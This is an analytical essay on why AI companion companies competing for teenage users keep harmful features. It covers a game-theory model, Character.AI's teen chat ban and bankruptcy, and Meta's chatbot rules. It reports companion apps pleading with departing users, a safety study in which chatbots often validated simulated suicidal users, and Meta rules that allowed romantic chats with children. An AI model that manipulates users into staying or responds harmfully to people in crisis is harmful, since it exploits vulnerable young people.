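# Why AI companies racing for young users do not restrain harmful features alone, and what could make them act together

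## Why one company's restraint may not protect children

Children and teenagers use AI chatbots for schoolwork, for fun and, in smaller numbers, for company. Some of the features that keep them talking may also harm them, and chatbot companies compete for the same young users. A company that removes or limits such a feature while its rivals keep theirs (unilateral restraint) risks losing users. The children it meant to protect may also move to another product that still has the feature (displacement).

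Companies face a collective action problem when all of them would be better off if a feature were gone everywhere, but each gains by keeping its own. Overfishing is the textbook example. Whether chatbots for children fit this pattern is disputed, and the remedy depends on the answer. A company that keeps the feature only because its rivals do needs a rule that binds them too, whereas one that would profit from the feature regardless needs a reason to give up the profit.

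Much of the dispute concerns companion chatbots, AI systems that simulate a friend, partner or character in a continuing relationship. The term covers apps sold for this purpose, such as Replika, and also a general-purpose chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT when a teenager treats it as a friend.

### The features at issue

Four features come up repeatedly: romantic role-play, constant agreement, prompts to keep talking, and memory. All four work best in open-ended chat because a conversation with no fixed task or script has no natural end.

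In romantic role-play the chatbot plays a boyfriend, a girlfriend or a character in a love story, and the story gives the user a reason to come back. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that teenagers had probably written about chatbots. Some users described role-play as a safe place to rehearse relationships or try out an identity. Others described romantic or sexual turns they had not asked for.

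Constant agreement, which researchers call sycophancy, makes a chatbot easier company than a person. Darja Djordjevic, a fellow at Stanford's Brainstorm Lab for Mental Health Innovation, told The American Prospect that chatbots validate views that an involved adult would not support. Gaia Bernstein, a law professor at Seton Hall University, argued in the 2026 Brookings webinar *AI companion bots as a public health issue* that children learn social skills through friction, such as embarrassment, disagreement and heartbreak. A companion that always approves gives them no practice in dealing with these experiences.

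Prompts to keep talking are the most obvious of the four. The chatbot ends its answer with a question, the app sends a notification after a few hours of silence, or the chatbot responds to a goodbye with a plea to stay.

Memory works more slowly, by giving the user something like a shared history with a chatbot that can recall last month's quarrel with a parent. Namvarpour and colleagues found that users could experience forgotten details and outages as trouble in a relationship. Knowing that the system was artificial did not prevent guilt or grief. Memory also gives teenagers a reason to stay with an app, since changing apps means leaving that history behind. A company that keeps memory but drops romantic role-play should therefore lose fewer users than one that drops both.

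These posts show how attachment can grow but not how often it does, because the researchers found them by searching for words about dependence and distress. The researchers also relied on a language model to guess from the text whether the writer was 13 to 17. The posts don't measure how many extra hours of use each feature brings. The commercial motive is easier to document. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) cites XiaoIce, a companion chatbot whose developers explicitly optimised it for engagement, the industry's word for how much and how often people use a product.

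### How many teenagers use chatbots and companions

Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) presents the newest US figures, which date from late October 2026. They come from a nationally representative survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17 by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on media. Among teenagers, 77% had used AI in their free time and 47% did so at least weekly. Among nine-year-olds, 36% had used it in their free time, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. Age assurance, meaning any method of finding out whether a user is a minor, such as checking identity documents or estimating age from behaviour, was evidently keeping few of these children out.

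A second survey from the same week covered 5,500 schoolchildren aged 9 to 17. According to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), 90% had used a chatbot, and nearly two-thirds used one for schoolwork and also either as a companion or when they felt stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. The Jed Foundation, the mental health charity that ran the survey, reports in *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (2026) that more than half of middle and high school students turn to AI when they feel sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed.

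Companionship is much harder to measure than use. The most quoted figure comes from Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), which found that 72% of 1,060 teenagers had used AI companions and 52% used them regularly. Only 33% used them for social purposes such as friendship, emotional support or romance. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) reports far lower figures from a survey in September and October 2025. It found that 16% of teenagers had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice, compared with 57% for search and 54% for schoolwork. Growth over the year may explain part of the gap between the surveys, but the wording of the questions probably explains more.

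It is even less clear how many students have had romantic relationships with AI. Nearly one in five high school students told the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, that they or someone they knew had had one, according to WDEF's *Nearly 1 In 5 High Schoolers Reports AI Romantic Relationships*. Because the question included acquaintances, dozens of students could have reported the same relationship, so the figure is not the share of students who have had one themselves.

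How attached teenagers are to AI products matters as much to competition as how many use them. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 children that March, has the best detail. Of the children who used AI, 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, including 45% of the lonelier ones and 31% of the rest. Only 5% of all children would take such a problem to a chatbot before a person. A month without AI would be hard for 20% of users and 42% of daily users. ChatGPT was the tool that 40% used most, followed by Google's products at 24%, and no companion app was among the main answers. In the October survey, just 11% of teenage users said they enjoyed AI "a lot". Most young users therefore seem to treat AI as a convenient tool, and a rule about companion features matters mainly to the minority who seem attached to it.

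Whether the features harm children is less settled than the public debate suggests. Students who used AI when in emotional distress were more likely to report poor mental health and a history of suicidal thoughts, but the Jed Foundation's Kayla Anderson told NPR that the data cannot show whether the AI use or the mental health problems came first. Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, said preliminary data from other researchers suggest that each may affect the other.

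### An audit of five companion apps

In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined what companion apps show new users. From more than 130 apps, they chose the five with the most users that focused on simulated relationships and let users customise the character: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. In each app, a researcher followed a fixed script through sign-up, free use and a paid subscription, then stayed away for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see which notifications arrived. Two researchers independently annotated each app's recordings of the stages after sign-up. The results describe the apps as they were in November 2025.

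The annotators counted dark patterns, which are interfaces that steer choices or information to benefit the designer at the expense of the user's welfare, whether or not the designer intended this. They found many in all five apps. They logged 87 cases of unclear, missing, late, false or misleading information and 100 cases of skewed choices. More than half of the skewed choices gave one option undue prominence, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny X. A further 89 cases fitted no established category, and the annotators disagreed more often on those. Another 171 annotations recorded design that presents the character as human, with moods, hunger, a job or plans for a coffee date.

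Much of this design uses the relationship itself to bring users back. Replika, Linky and Paradot tracked the closeness of the relationship in levels, and higher levels unlocked features such as greater "intimacy". They also gave users virtual money for their first use of the app each day. Linky and Paradot paid users for turning on notifications as well. When the researcher wrote that they would unsubscribe and delete the app, most of the apps replied with expressions of sadness or requests for reasons. Nomi's reply included "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply".

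The audit is limited because researchers rather than teenagers carried out the sessions, the sessions were short, and single messages do not test a model systematically. It documents design but does not measure how that design affects users.

Two of its findings bear on whether competition prevents restraint, and they suggest different answers. Every app nudged users to log in regularly. This could be because no company dared to stop, or because the five companies had separately noticed that nudging was profitable. Erotic content varied widely. Linky accounted for 24 of the 32 annotations for objectification and erotica, and Replika for none. Both were among the five largest apps, so a company could apparently hold back on erotic content and keep a large audience, though the two apps may simply attract different people.

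### The problem as a game with numbers

In a simple example with illustrative numbers, two firms, A and B, share the teenage market, and each decides whether to keep a feature such as romantic role-play. If both keep it, each earns 10 from teenagers. If only one drops it, that firm earns 4 and its rival earns 14. If both drop it, each earns 8. A firm that keeps the feature also bears an expected legal and reputational cost, *d*, equal to the losses from lawsuits, fines and bad press multiplied by their probability.

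| | B keeps the feature | B drops the feature |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the feature** | A: 10 − *d*; B: 10 − *d* | A: 14 − *d*; B: 4 |
| **A drops the feature** | A: 4; B: 14 − *d* | A: 8; B: 8 |

If B keeps the feature, A earns 10 − *d* by keeping it and 4 by dropping it, so A keeps it whenever *d* is below 6. If B drops the feature, A earns 14 − *d* by keeping it and 8 by dropping it, so the threshold is again 6. A's best choice is therefore the same whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B.

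Each firm gets 10 − *d* if both keep the feature and 8 if both drop it, so together they would prefer to drop it once *d* exceeds 2. The thresholds 2 and 6 divide the values of *d* into three ranges.

**When *d* is below 2**, the firms want the feature even as a pair. At *d* = 1 each earns 9 with it and would earn 8 under a common rule, so no industry pact will form. The problem is an externality rather than a trap for the firms. An externality is a harm that a product does to someone other than its maker, here children and their families. If the feature does them more than 2 worth of uncompensated harm, that harm outweighs the firms' joint gain of 2 and society loses overall, but the firms still have no reason to care.

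**When *d* is between 2 and 6**, the firms face a collective action problem. At *d* = 4, each firm earns 6 if both keep the feature and 8 if both drop it. If only one drops it, that firm earns 4 and its rival earns 10. Each firm therefore earns more by keeping the feature, whatever the other does, so both keep it. Both would earn more under a common rule that made them drop it.

The firms could promise each other to drop the feature. At *d* = 4, a firm that breaks the promise gains 2 at once, then loses 2 in every later period if its rival responds by restoring the feature for good. Keeping the promise is worthwhile if the firm values the next period's earnings at least half as much as this period's. That seems manageable for two patient firms that can watch each other, but much harder in a crowded market. Rauh and colleagues cite a count of 337 active companion apps in July 2025, up from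 16 in 2022.

**When *d* is above 6**, each firm drops the feature on its own, without needing a pact. At *d* = 7, if the rival keeps the feature, a firm earns 3 by keeping it too and 4 by dropping it.

The middle range exists because some users move to the rival when one firm drops the feature alone. That firm loses 6, of which 4 goes to its rival and 2 disappears because some teenagers use chatbots less. If earnings track use, two thirds of the lost use has moved instead of ending. The 4 that goes to the rival is also the gap between the two thresholds. If no users moved, dropping the feature would cost a firm 2 whether it acted alone or with its rival. Both thresholds would then be 2, and competition would not create a collective action problem.

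Unilateral restraint still does some good in the example. Use of the feature across the market falls from 20 units to 14. Of the restrained firm's original 10 units, 4 continue without the feature, 2 stop, and 4 move to the rival's version. Because only 4 of the 10 move, children gain overall unless the rival's version does more than two and a half times as much harm per unit of use as the restrained firm's did. This average may mislead, though, because the teenagers most attached to a feature are plausibly the most likely both to follow it to a rival and to be harmed.

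The example also assumes that both firms face the same *d*, but real firms differ. A famous company with money and a reputation is worth suing, while the maker of an obscure app may be hard to find. If *d* is 7 for A and 1 for B, A drops the feature, B keeps it, and B earns 13. B would refuse any pact, since it would cut B's earnings to 8. A would welcome a binding rule, which would raise A's earnings from 4 to 8. By this reasoning, we should expect large, exposed companies to sincerely ask for rules that bind their smaller rivals.

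Remedies change these numbers in different ways. A duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to users, raises *d* by making lawsuits easier to win. A safety floor is a minimum standard that binds every competitor, so no firm loses market share by meeting it. It moves both firms to 8 each. One way to set a floor is through a registered code, which industry drafts and a regulator approves and can then enforce by law. In the United States, preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject, could extend a floor to the whole country or remove the floors that states have set.

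### Is competition really the reason?

Bernstein (2026) argues in *From bans to recalls*, a Brookings Institution policy brief published in May, that "no single company operating AI companion bots can act safely alone". A company that tried would lose to competitors vying for engagement, so the market will not correct itself. Bernstein proposes creating a safety floor through a power to recall unsafe companions.

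At the webinar a few days later, Bernstein said that a company that makes its companion less human-like and less sycophantic loses users to competitors, and that the result is a "race to the bottom" that rewards speed. Bernstein thinks many companies are uneasy about the risks, but users who notice guardrails on one platform move on to the next.

In the example, a company that is uneasy about the risks has a *d* above 2, and one that cannot act alone has a *d* below 6. The argument is coherent and each step is plausible, but Bernstein gave no figures on how many users move and relied on a personal impression that companies are uneasy. The word "no" is also too strong, because a company with a *d* above 6 does act alone. Whether *d* exceeds 6 depends on the company and the feature, as the contrast between Linky and Replika suggests.

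Other explanations fit much of the same conduct. One is that companies profit from the features and do not want a common rule, as in the example where *d* is below 2. A Public Citizen study described in The American Prospect concluded that large technology companies would be unlikely to put safety before profit "without a fight". The magazine also reported that industry lobbyists had pressed Congress to stop states from regulating AI. This lobbying is evidence against the view that companies want a common rule, but it isn't decisive, because a company can object to fifty different state rules and still want one national rule, and a trade group speaks for members whose interests differ.

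A more charitable explanation is that the companies did not foresee the harm. Knox and colleagues suggest, as hypotheses for others to test, that harmful traits may come from short product-design cycles and the lack of settled norms for relationships with AI, as well as from commercial incentives and optimising for engagement. If companies did not foresee the harm, their estimates of *d* were too low, and better information would lead them to change course without any rule. But a company could claim surprise far more easily in 2023 than after the lawsuits of the following years.

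Bernstein may be wrong about the market, and safety may win customers among parents and schools. Erin Mote, who runs the education nonprofit InnovateEDU, told the webinar that the school district of Winterset, Iowa, had banned companions, which gives suppliers hoping to sell to such a district a strong reason to leave companion features out. If restraint brought a firm an extra 3 from families and schools, the firm would earn 7 by dropping the feature while its rival kept it. It would then act alone once *d* passed 3 instead of 6. The size of this bonus depends on who chooses the product. Common Sense Media found that 44% of children who use AI do so on a school device, where adults decide. But 78% use it on a device of their own, and 41% of young users had never talked with a parent about using AI safely. Safety is therefore probably a stronger selling point for a homework helper than for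 a chatbot that children confide in.

The most direct test would compare teenagers' use of a company's product and its rivals' products before and after the company drops a feature. If rivals gain most of the use the company loses, competition is a real constraint. If most of the lost use doesn't move to rivals, the company has given up revenue, but its rivals were not the obstacle. If the company loses little use, or families and schools make up for the loss, it could afford restraint. Companies have these numbers but rarely publish them, so outsiders must rely on app downloads and surveys.

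Internal documents can distinguish motives that look identical from outside. A memo that approves a feature because a rival already has it supports the competitive explanation, while one that considers only revenue supports the profit explanation. If safety staff warned the company before launch, it cannot claim ignorance. Lobbying is also informative, but public statements are weak evidence because a company risks nothing by supporting a bill that has no chance of passing. A better test is how the company lobbies on a rule that would bind every competitor equally and might pass. A company in the middle range should support it, and a company with *d* below 2 should try to weaken it.

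Timing is the most visible evidence of why a company acted, but also the easiest to misread. Character.AI banned open-ended chat for under-18s after facing wrongful-death lawsuits. The ban could mean that litigation had pushed the company's *d* above 6, or that the company had only then learned of the harm.

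## Character.AI ends open-ended chat for teenagers

Character.AI exists partly because Google would not release a chatbot that two of its engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had built. They left in frustration and founded Character.AI in 2021. The company raised nearly $200 million from investors, according to Creative Collaboration's *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users* (2025). Its service, which lets people create characters and talk to them, was open to the public by September 2022.

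Google's caution therefore held this kind of chatbot back for about a year. Its own staff became its rival, because they could take what they knew with them. Google lost little in the end, since in 2024 it agreed to license Character.AI's technology and both founders went back to work there. Character.AI had meanwhile taken most of the risk of offering such chatbots to teenagers, although Google later faced some of it too. Fortune (2026) reported that the two companies agreed in January 2026 to settle lawsuits brought by families. Google would have found it harder to hold back anyway once OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the founders' departure probably made companion chatbots arrive sooner rather than making them possible.

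### The decision of October 2025

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI, which had let users as young as 13 message its chatbots, announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. In the weeks before the deadline, it capped their chats at two hours a day and then lowered the cap in steps. A year later the company told a court that its active users averaged about two hours a day, so if teenagers were typical, the initial cap restricted only the heavier users among them.

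The company planned to identify minors by estimating ages with its own model and outside tools such as Persona, with face scans and identity documents as a fallback. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about this plan, though child safety advocates praised the ban. The Kentucky Attorney General alleged in a complaint against the company that the ban was incomplete and the age checks were weak.

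Character.AI kept part of its product open to teenagers and said it was working on ways for them to make videos, stories and streams with AI characters. The main replacement for open-ended chat was Stories, interactive fiction in which the user makes choices within a plot. A story can still be absorbing, but unlike the chat, it ends. The company was therefore trying to keep its teenage audience while dropping the feature that had drawn most of the complaints.

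Karandeep Anand, then chief executive, presented the ban as an example to the industry. Anand told The New York Times that for teenagers "chatbots are not the way for entertainment". In remarks carried by Creative Collaboration, Anand hoped the policy would put everyone on a safer path and said user backlash would not change it. The company told Fortune (2025) that it was going further than its peers.

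Character.AI was also under more pressure than most of its rivals. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) attributed the decision to growing pressure from lawmakers and "a raft of lawsuits". Fortune observed that the change might protect the company from further legal action. Character.AI's expected legal costs may therefore have grown large enough to make it act alone.

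Character.AI had known of the allegations for a year when it banned open-ended chat for teenagers, so recent discovery of the harm explains the decision less well. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, and other families followed. The company may have needed some of that year to build Stories and the age checks, but it kept open-ended chat for teenagers until the lawsuits had multiplied. The ban was voluntary only in the narrow sense that no court or regulator had ordered it.

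The ban also cost the company little, at least by its own figures. Anand said less than 10% of users gave an age under 18, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. Subscriptions started at about $8 a month, and presumably fewer teenagers than adults can pay that. A ban is an unusually easy choice for a company with few paying teenagers and many lawsuits over teenage users. Its example would put little pressure on a rival with many young users and no lawsuits.

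### What happened to the users

Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users when it announced the ban. By October 2026 it had 12 million, about 40% fewer, according to a court filing described in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026).

If the company's count of minors was right, the ban can explain only part of the fall in users. By that count, fewer than 10% of its 20 million users were minors, or fewer than 2 million people. Even if all of them had left, they would account for less than a quarter of the fall. Either many more minors used the service than admitted their age, or most of the people who left were adults.

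I expect some of both. Children who want an adult account have a reason to give a false age, and many already get past the age limits of popular chatbots. Adults also had reasons to leave. The company introduced advertising in mid-2025 and moved to cheaper models, and Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, described the product as "enshittified", meaning that its maker had degraded it to save or make money. The two user counts may also not be strictly comparable. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, points out that the chief executive's court declaration did not make clear whether the company counted the 12 million before or after it shut teenagers out.

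Teenagers who lost their chats could switch to Stories, pass as adults on the same site, move to another chatbot or stop. Jones reported in *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* that they were unhappy as access ended. This suggests they valued the feature, but it doesn't show which of the four options they chose.

If 2 million teenagers each chatted for the average two hours a day, the ban removed 4 million hours of chat daily. Both numbers are high-end guesses for self-declared minors, though minors who did not declare their age would add to them.

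Teenagers could spend those hours on many rival apps, provided that the apps' age checks let them in. These rivals included the five large companion apps that Rauh and colleagues audited in the month the ban took full effect. Companion apps earned $150 million on mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as in the first quarter of 2023, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). That is an average of $50 million a month. Character.AI's revenue from all sources never passed $5.3 million a month, so it probably received no more than about a tenth of what people and advertisers spent on such apps.

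None of these figures are based on tracking the same teenagers across products, so the share who moved is unknown. Most of the growth in companion revenue since 2023 came before the ban, and it includes revenue from adults.

Anand's hope that other companies would follow is also difficult to test, because several were under pressure at once. Before Character.AI made its decision, Meta had already announced controls that would let parents block their children from chatting with AI characters, so those controls cannot have been a response to it. Even if a rival made changes later, it might have done so more because of its own lawsuits than because of Character.AI's example.

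### Were the alternatives safer in a crisis?

How much displacement matters depends on how much the product a teenager moves to differs from the one they left. The best comparison covers an extreme but important case, a user who is thinking about suicide. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested six products between May and July 2026 for *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*. The team came from the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a Singapore government agency, and FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation.

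The researchers wrote profiles of six fictional people, including a teenage boy and a teenage girl. A language model played each person in 20-turn conversations with each chatbot. The person had suicidal thoughts but no plan in half of the conversations, and had a plan in the other half. On Character.AI, the researchers tested a best friend, a therapist and a "bully cheerleader" as separate characters. The study produced 960 conversations, 120 for each product or character.

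A second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, then labelled each chatbot reply for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as agreeing that things are hopeless, standing in for professional care or helping with a plan. It also labelled protective behaviour, such as referring the person to a crisis service. The table gives the share of conversations in which a chatbot showed harmful behaviour at least five times.

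| Product | Conversations with five or more instances of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, bully cheerleader | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, best friend | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The chatbots differed mainly in how they responded to the danger, not in whether they noticed it. Grok recognised the crisis in 85% of conversations and still behaved harmfully in most of them. The companion apps often listened warmly but rarely directed people to help. Their crisis-referral coverage was 5.4%, compared with 82.9% for the general chatbots. They also got worse when the person had a plan. Replika's average rose from 6 to 18 instances of harmful behaviour per conversation, and that of Character.AI's best friend rose from about 11 to 21. GPT-5.5's average fell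 from 3.0 to 1.3.

Liao and colleagues report that, in conversations without a plan using the two teenage profiles, companion apps averaged 10.6 instances of harmful behaviour per conversation and general chatbots averaged 4.2. The second average includes Grok, so it probably understates the advantage of the better general chatbots.

On this evidence, most displaced teenagers did not end up with weaker safeguards, because Character.AI's were among the weakest tested. Those who moved to ChatGPT probably gained a good deal of protection in a crisis, while those who moved to Replika or Grok faced roughly the same danger as before. Replika averaged 12 instances of harmful behaviour per conversation, and Character.AI's three characters averaged between 15 and 17. In the earlier example, displacement would cancel out the benefit of restraint if the alternative were two and a half times as harmful,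 and no product in the test was anywhere near that much more harmful than Character.AI.

Two things could upset this conclusion. The first is that different users may move to different products. ChatGPT is the most popular tool among young people, so it is the natural fallback for casual users. A teenager attached to a romantic character is more likely to look for another companion app, perhaps one of the hundreds that nobody has tested. If the most vulnerable users chose the products with the weakest safeguards, the average would not show it.

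Second, the researchers tested Character.AI more than half a year after it officially ended open-ended chat for teenagers. The company had been cutting its computing costs in the meantime, so the version teenagers had used may have been safer or more dangerous than the one in the table. The tests with fictional teenagers also used each chatbot's ordinary public version, and accounts registered to minors may be treated more strictly.

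The study's profiles reflect life in Singapore, including the local variety of English. Six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour, but GPT-5.4 applied them, so one OpenAI model was judging another. These choices could change the difference between GPT-5.5 and Claude by a few percentage points, but they are unlikely to explain the gap between 17% and 85%. The study also covers only crises and doesn't measure dependence over months, so it can't show whether ChatGPT is a better companion for a lonely teenager who is not suicidal.

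### Did restraint ruin the company?

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, less than a year after shutting teenagers out of open-ended chat. It used Chapter 11 of the US bankruptcy code, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. The accounts don't support the obvious conclusion that a company that holds back alone will go under.

Colin Adams, by then the chief executive, described the company's finances in a sworn declaration. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) summarises the cost figures reported by the news site 404 Media, and Rijo gives the revenue.

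| | Computing cost per month | Revenue per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $13.8 million | $0.6 million from subscriptions in January |
| 2025 | $10 million | $0.5 million from advertising in July, plus subscriptions |
| 2026 | $7.0 million (average, January to August) | $5.3 million in August, the highest ever |

Revenue peaked nine months after the ban took full effect, but the company never took in more than $5.3 million in a month. Computing alone cost 2.6 times that amount a month in 2024 and nearly twice that amount in 2025. Teenagers could chat freely for almost all of those two years, and the company lost more money then than after the ban. Adams described the loss of $8 million to $9 million a month in August 2026 as an improvement.

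Revenue might have grown even faster if teenagers had stayed. To cover a loss of $8 million, they would have had to bring in one and a half times as much as all the remaining users together. If they made up a tenth of users and spent like everyone else, they would have added about $0.6 million a month.

They would also have cost money to serve. In 2026 the company spent about $0.58 a month on computing for each of its 12 million users and earned about $0.44 from each. The cost figure is a rough average, because some computing goes to training models rather than answering users. Still, a company in this position may save money by losing a user who doesn't subscribe. Unlike the company in the earlier example, Character.AI had no profit on the average user to lose by dropping a feature.

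Lawsuits are a more likely cause of the company's financial trouble than the ban. Its court application blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Its public statement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), cited "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and did not mention the ban. But the business was losing money even without legal costs. Salaries and benefits came to about $2.5 million a month in 2026. Together with the $7.0 million for computing, they exceeded the best month's revenue by more than $4 million. Koebler reports that the company said its business was unsustainable even without the legal problems.

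*Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney* (Rijo, 2026) also reports, from another court filing, that insurers paid money into the company's main bank account for some legal settlements. The company therefore did not bear the full cost of the harm that families alleged, even after it settled.

Character.AI was losing money every month and depended on investors. According to Rijo's account of the declaration, lawsuits and regulators scared those investors away. Many employees also left because they doubted that the company would last. The ban could have done damage that monthly revenue does not capture, since investors pay for the prospect of growth and banning young users reduces it. If anything, though, the company suffered from having offered teenagers open-ended chat for years rather than from ending it.

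Competition may have hurt Character.AI through price. Koebler argued that many AI companies have similar costs, but OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly raised new money, while Google and Meta can pay for chatbots out of their advertising revenue. A small company that charges $8 a month must compete with rivals that can afford to offer chatbots for free. That disadvantage existed with or without the ban, and a common safety rule would not have removed it.

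So the bankruptcy is poor evidence either way about whether a company can afford to restrain itself alone. The company was already losing more than its entire revenue, so its failure doesn't show what a ban would cost a profitable one. Executives elsewhere may still wrongly conclude that restraint is unaffordable, because the company that publicly went furthest was bankrupt within a year.

### The sale, and the chats

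Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, backed by an investment fund called Octave Fund I, won the bidding for Character.AI's app, brand and AI models at an auction on 1 December 2026. It raised its offer from $10 million to $24.7 million in cash, or more than $32 million with other payments, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Investors had valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023.

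Disney won a separate licence to some of the technology for $20 million. In 2025 Disney had demanded that Character.AI remove Disney characters, alleging that the chatbots were sometimes "harmful and dangerous to children". By the time of the bankruptcy, 66 of Character.AI's 86 employees had accepted jobs at Disney. Like Google in 2024, Disney was getting staff and a licence to the technology without taking over the app. Of the 18 employees who remained, six worked on safety.

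Both deals still need approval from a bankruptcy judge in Delaware, who has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December 2026. The company expects to complete the deals around the end of that month.

The chat histories caused the most resistance. They belong to about 21 million US accounts, including more than 2 million held by minors. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to the sale, arguing that the company had promised users never to sell their data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). The Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the privacy policy "ambiguous" and, Smalley reports, quoted a chatbot on the site assuring a user that it would share nothing without permission. The court ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of user data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

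The company said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that adult users' accounts, characters and chats will pass to the buyer so that those users can continue as before. Accounts of users under 18 and the associated data will not pass to the buyer, and the company did not say whether it would delete them.

This protection depends on the same age checks as the ban. A 15-year-old who passed as an adult to keep chatting also counts as an adult in the sale, so their conversations will go to the new owner. The children who got around the ban are probably among those who cared most about their characters, and they may have confided more in them.

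Whether the ban lasts now depends on the buyer. Smirks and Pangs has promised to maintain Character.AI's safety standards, but a new owner that needs to turn a monthly loss into a profit could decide to let teenagers use open-ended chat again. In October, 40 state attorneys general asked the court to attach privacy and safety conditions to any sale, PYMNTS reported. If the judge agrees and the conditions cover open-ended chat for minors, the buyer would have to keep a ban that Character.AI could have reversed at any time, though rivals would not be bound by it.

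## Meta's rules for chatbots that talk to minors

Character.AI was a small company that lost money on its average user. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, took in $201 billion in 2025, according to PBS. At that rate, it takes in as much every 14 minutes as Character.AI did in its best month. If any company could afford to keep romantic role-play away from minors while rivals offered it, Meta could, but its internal rules permitted romantic conversations with children until reporters asked about them.

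### What the rules allowed

Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a document of more than 200 pages, defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training its chatbots. Reuters revealed its contents in August 2025, in a report that Global News carried as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to comment on a child's attractiveness. They included adoring remarks about the body of a shirtless eight-year-old as an acceptable example. Meta's minimum age for Facebook and Instagram is 13.

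The standards did prohibit chatbots from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable and, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, from describing sexual actions to a child during role-play. Whoever wrote these limits had thought about what to forbid, so the permissions are hard to dismiss as an oversight. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document, as had its chief ethicist. In Meta's favour, the document set out the most that trainers should allow, and cautioned that acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

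Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. After Reuters sent questions, the company deleted the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role-play with children. Andy Stone, a spokesman, called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta declined to release the revised version. US Senator Hawley (2025) complained in a letter to the company that it had made retractions only after the rules became public. Senator Markey urged Meta "again" to keep minors away from its chatbots, so the company had heard the concern before.

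### How the rules came about

Meta started out more cautious than its competitors. The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025), which drew on accounts from people who had worked on the chatbots, traces the company's move away from caution to Defcon, a hacker conference, in 2023. Contestants tried to make different companies' chatbots misbehave, and Meta's proved far harder to corrupt than its rivals' but also more boring. Product managers then told staff that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was upset that the team was being too cautious. Meta loosened its limits and exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content.

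The contest was an odd benchmark. Other companies' chatbots misbehaved because hackers were trying to break them, and those companies presumably saw this as a fault to fix. Although Meta compared itself with its rivals, it was not matching a feature they had decided to sell.

Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes internal emails and messages from early 2024 that New Mexico's attorney general obtained for a lawsuit against Meta. In January, Ravi Sinha, head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic characters under 18, writing that this was not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global safety head, agreed that staff should push to block it. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, feared that sexual conversation could become the main way teenagers used the companions, and asked whether that was "really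 what we want these products to be known for".

According to one February message, Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers, and did not want adults to use underage characters for romance. But he also wanted rules "less restrictive than proposed" and a public case based on "choice and non-censorship", according to a summary of a meeting that month. In March an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", but that the AI group's leaders had refused, "stating Mark decision".

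The same exchange mentions work on "Romance AI chatbots" that under-18s would be allowed to use. This is the best evidence against Meta's explanation that the leaked passages were a mistake, because a team building such a product would need a rule that lets a chatbot talk romantically with a minor.

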